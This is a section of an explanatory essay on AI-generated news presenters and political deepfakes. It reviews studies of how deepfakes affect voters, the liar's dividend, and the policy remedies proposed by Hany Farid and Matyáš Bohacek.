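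Most of the organisations said they wanted efficiency, personalised news or a reputation for innovation. Canavilhas and colleagues thought job losses were unlikely because the organisations presented AI anchors as help with heavy workloads or niche programmes. This is weak evidence, since few employers announce that a new technology will eliminate jobs, and the survey did not track staff numbers. One company on the list, Channel 1 in the United States, used AI anchors for everything it showed and had people check the content. A student researcher named Ali told the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) that a close look at the anchors' mouths and gestures showed they were artificial.

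The British broadcaster Channel 4 (2025) kept up the pretence for much longer than CNN had. On 20 October 2025 its documentary series *Dispatches* showed *Will AI Take My Job?*, whose presenter narrated the film and appeared to report from several locations. Viewers learned only in the closing moments that she did not exist. Seraphinne Vallora, an AI fashion brand, had generated her from written prompts. She was not a copy of a real person, so viewers had no original to compare her with.

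Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, said the channel would not be "making a habit of" using AI presenters because it concentrates on fact-checked, impartial and trusted journalism, which she said AI cannot do. This is a better argument against replacing reporters than against replacing newsreaders, who often read material that other people have checked. Compton also said the stunt showed how easily a broadcaster could fool its audience with material they could not verify. Nick Parnes, chief executive of the production company, said that using an AI presenter instead of a human was becoming more economical every week, which was "maybe not so good for people's careers".

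Other broadcasters have been less hesitant. In June 2026 Happy TV became the first national channel in Serbia to use AI newsreaders. According to the headline of *Elképesztő fordulat az országos tévében* (Kónya, 2026), the channel forgot to tell viewers. Lebanon's public broadcaster introduced the country's first AI presenter, Talia, around the beginning of November. *O prezentatoare TV generată de inteligența artificială stârnește controverse* (Jucan, 2026) reports that her appearance caused controversy.

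Anchors can also lose their jobs without being replaced by AI. In *Austerity and cost-cutting is causing TV news to lose its personality*, Tornoe describes American local newscasts with no anchor, at a time of shrinking audiences and budgets. AI presenters have spread since the Cooper experiment, but none of these sources shows how many people they have replaced.

### Borrowing a presenter's authority

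After a deepfake of a Voice of America anchor appeared in 2023, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that such forgers "essentially hijack" a news outlet's trustworthiness. He also called anchors "the face of trust in conventional media" (Scott, 2023, *Deepfake Video Impersonates VOA Russian Service Anchor, Underscoring AI Concerns*).

Gohsen and colleagues describe how a forger could exploit that trust without showing the anchor. The forger clones the anchor's voice from published news videos and uses it to read a false report over genuine news footage or general background pictures. Viewers are used to hearing newsreaders they cannot see. With no face on screen, there are no poorly synced lips for them to notice, and the forger can skip the lip-syncing that Bohacek and Farid needed for television.

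An experiment in Britain gives some support to the idea that a fake speaker's reputation matters. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave people a written account of an invented hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, each with 1,250 people. In the second, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions.

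Viewers thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty when the accuser was the doctor rather than the fraudster. Her reputation affected their judgement more than a warning that the video was a deepfake. However, a doctor and a fraudster are an extreme comparison, and none of the viewers knew the witness. A deepfake of an anchor they have watched for years could have a larger effect, or they might notice sooner that something is wrong.

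### Can deepfakes decide a close election?

In the programme that the artificial Cooper introduced, Farid first responded to people who doubt that deepfakes can change an election. According to CNN's transcript, he said that tens of thousands of votes had separated the candidates in the previous two national elections. He must have meant votes in the decisive states, since the national margins ran to millions. He argued that someone who knew which towns and kinds of voters to target could "carpet bomb them with misinformation", and that moving 80,000 votes would be enough to win.

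The argument shows how small an effect could be and still matter. It does not show that deepfakes can produce that effect, or that they work better than older kinds of lies. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) found that the many warnings before that election did not match what happened. After the 2024 election, Farid wrote in The Cairo Review that the effect of deepfakes on the result was "difficult to quantify", but he had no doubt that they were present. Fake images of black people embracing Donald Trump drew millions of views, and Russia-linked videos purported to show an official destroying ballots marked for Trump.

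Even counting deepfakes can exaggerate the threat. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* describes an analysis of a Purdue University deepfake database, focused particularly on the 2024 election. Most of the political deepfakes in the database were not meant to mislead. Some were satire, and many were meant to make a candidate look good.

Experiments can measure effects more directly. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021, and published the results in 2026. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a fake one. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with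 the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch fake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants.

Participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. Fact-checks made viewers more doubtful of the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Participants did not change their broader political views, and most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded by the end of the week.

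These results support a narrower version of Farid's argument. A fake that damages a candidate for a few days could matter if it appeared just before a close vote and the right voters saw it. But the participants rated politicians rather than voting, and they saw the fakes without the competing news of a real campaign. The videos also used voice actors and had small visual faults. Even these unconvincing fakes did some harm, and better ones might do more.

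A study in Ireland came closer to measuring votes. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that deepfakes made by an undergraduate made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians shown. But the same false claims were often about as effective in plain text as in video. If that holds more widely, shifting Farid's 80,000 votes may depend more on the lie and how well a campaign targets it than on the quality of the video.

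Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90 per cent of the ads. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 total was less than about $63,000 by these figures.

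The $187 million is what campaigns paid to get the ads seen, and it doesn't measure how many voters changed their minds. Many of the ads were probably not deepfakes. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an earlier count of at least 164 ads, included any ad that AI had generated or enhanced. Such a count can include an ad with a synthetic street scene as well as one that shows a politician saying something he never said.

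### The liar's dividend

Farid also argued on CNN that convincing fakes help people deny the truth. If a microphone catches a politician saying something inappropriate, he said, the politician can call the recording fake: "You don't have to cop to it." This advantage is known as the liar's dividend. Politicians can benefit from it without making a deepfake, as long as the public knows that someone could have made one.

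In The Cairo Review, Farid gave an example from the 2024 campaign. Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had posted AI-generated pictures of large crowds at its rallies, but the crowds were real. Farid thought the claim might be more than vanity, because Trump had said he would deny the result if he lost, and casting doubt on the crowds could help him allege fraud later.

A case in Sudan offers some evidence of how well such a denial works. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a damaging recording of him and two other men. Investigators established that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared reactions to Ardol's statement with reactions to a tweet containing an actual deepfake. Fewer people believed the false denial than the deepfake, but people were more uncertain about the denial. That uncertainty may be enough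 for a politician, since voters who cannot decide whether a recording is real may not hold it against him.

Doubt about whether a video is real can also do damage when nobody is lying. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* describes how Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video in early 2019 after months out of public view. The video was apparently genuine, but members of the military believed it was fake and attempted a coup.

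Farid's second argument has clearer examples than his first, because it is easier to document a politician disowning a real recording than to separate a deepfake's effect on an election result from everything else that influences voters. How often these denials succeed is still largely unknown.

Warnings about deepfakes can make the problem worse. In both experiments by Spearing and colleagues, some participants read just before watching the video that it had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. They were less inclined to think Whittaker guilty than people who got no warning, but more inclined than those who never saw the video. Even combined with the unflattering introduction, a warning removed only about half of the effect the video had with a respected doctor as the witness and no warning.

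People who saw the warning also trusted the voiceover less, although the warning did not mention it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that general warnings about synthetic media do little to help people spot fakes and often reduce their trust in everything. The warning in the experiment stayed on screen alone for at least five seconds, so a small label on a social media post would probably have less effect.

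### Farid's remedies

Farid called for reasonable and proportional measures that would still leave room for creative uses of the technology in *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media* (2025). His article in The Cairo Review gives more detail, starting with content credentials, the signed data attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. The industry standard C2PA combines this data with an invisible watermark and a digital signature derived from the content, which can identify a file even after someone has removed the credentials. Farid wants every AI service to be required to use C2PA.

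The main difficulty is that a forger can choose software that adds no credentials. As *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) points out, malicious users can run downloaded tools on their own computers without oversight. Credentials may be more useful for proving that something is real. A politician would find it harder to call a recording fake if the camera had signed it, but many recordings are made on devices that don't sign them.

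Farid also wants social media companies, and the advertisers, payment companies and hosting services that support them, to take more responsibility for what the platforms host and recommend. Scientific American describes his aim as going after "the choke points that make digital deception cheap and profitable". One objection is that platforms cannot easily judge intent. Since most of the political deepfakes in the Purdue database were not meant to mislead, a company worried about penalties might remove a lot of satire. Cutting off advertising money partly avoids that problem and could work against scams, but it would do little to stop a government that pays for its own propaganda.

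Farid praises American states that have legislated but argues that a patchwork of local laws cannot regulate the internet. He points to British, Australian and European Union laws as models for a national and international approach. Evidence from the midterms gives his argument some support. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure in many ads to the patchwork of state rules. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

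Kevin Goldberg of the Freedom Forum argued in 2023 that existing law could deal with deepfakes. *Combatting deepfakes* agrees that election fraud law might apply to whoever made the fake Biden call, but notes that it would not require the companies providing the tools to change anything. A new law could require changes, but the British experiments suggest that if it only required labels, many viewers would still be influenced by what they saw.

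Since Farid thinks ordinary people can do "very little" to spot a fake, he would rather have schools teach children where to find reliable news. In the Hameleers study, a short media literacy message had almost no measurable effect, but years of schooling might achieve more. A copied anchor is a harder problem because someone who has learned to trust CNN may also trust a fake Cooper, unless they have learned to check whether the clip came from CNN.

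Farid's last proposal is that researchers should think harder about how they release technology, and sometimes about whether to create it at all. His example is pix2pix, a program developed at Berkeley that changes the appearance of images, for instance by turning a daytime scene into night. Soon after its release as open-source software, other people used it to build DeepNude, which generated naked pictures of clothed women. Farid thinks the developers could and should have foreseen this. But pix2pix had many harmless uses, and if one laboratory holds back, another can still publish something similar.

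### Bohacek's remedies

Bohacek puts more emphasis on the companies that make the tools. He told Radio Prague International that they should be accountable when they let anyone generate images, audio or video of people without their consent. He also wants to update Section 230, the American law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. He accepts some of the reasoning behind it but thinks it needs more nuance now that AI can generate the content.

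The artificial Cooper would have met the consent test, since CNN asked for it and Cooper took part. A strict consent rule would hinder satire, because few politicians would agree to let a comedian copy them. Changing Section 230 could also restrict legitimate speech, since platforms might respond by deleting lawful material. Section 230 suits companies that host other people's videos better than companies whose own models generate them, so lawmakers could treat the two differently.

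Open-source software is a bigger obstacle to company accountability because no company can take it back. *Combatting deepfakes* proposes letting people use deepfake technology only through online services whose providers monitor requests and face penalties for negligence. That would make companies accountable, as Bohacek wants, but it would also have prevented him from making the Cooper copy with open-source tools.

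Bohacek himself also objected that several start-ups he advises ignore the European market because they think it has too much regulation, and he worries that Europe could become irrelevant in AI. He proposes regulating harmful uses such as deepfakes and being much more permissive with basic research, but the history of pix2pix shows that the two can be hard to separate.

### Informing the public or advertising the method

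Farid called for restraint, yet by putting a convincing fake anchor on national television, he and Bohacek showed would-be forgers as well as viewers that a student could make one. Farid defended the experiment to CNN by saying that people trying to protect the public from harmful content "have to understand what is possible".

How much a demonstration helps forgers depends on the details it gives them. The students in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues did much better once they had suitable programs and tutorials, so a list of working tools is probably more useful to a forger than the news that a fake is possible. On CNN, Bohacek did not name the tool he had used for the voice. Groh and colleagues explained in earlier versions of their paper how they had improved their fake presidential speeches, but later shared those details only on request, to reduce misuse.

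The broadcast probably gave forgers little they could not already find. Cheap voice cloning was already on sale, and the fake Cooper clip that Trump shared in May 2023 had shown that people would use it to imitate anchors. The broadcast may have done more harm to viewers' trust in genuine recordings. Farid told Watt, "This interview isn't real. I'm not real," to illustrate how far the doubt could go. The programme warned its audience about synthetic media in general. Such warnings often make people trust everything less, which could also help a politician who wants to deny a real recording.
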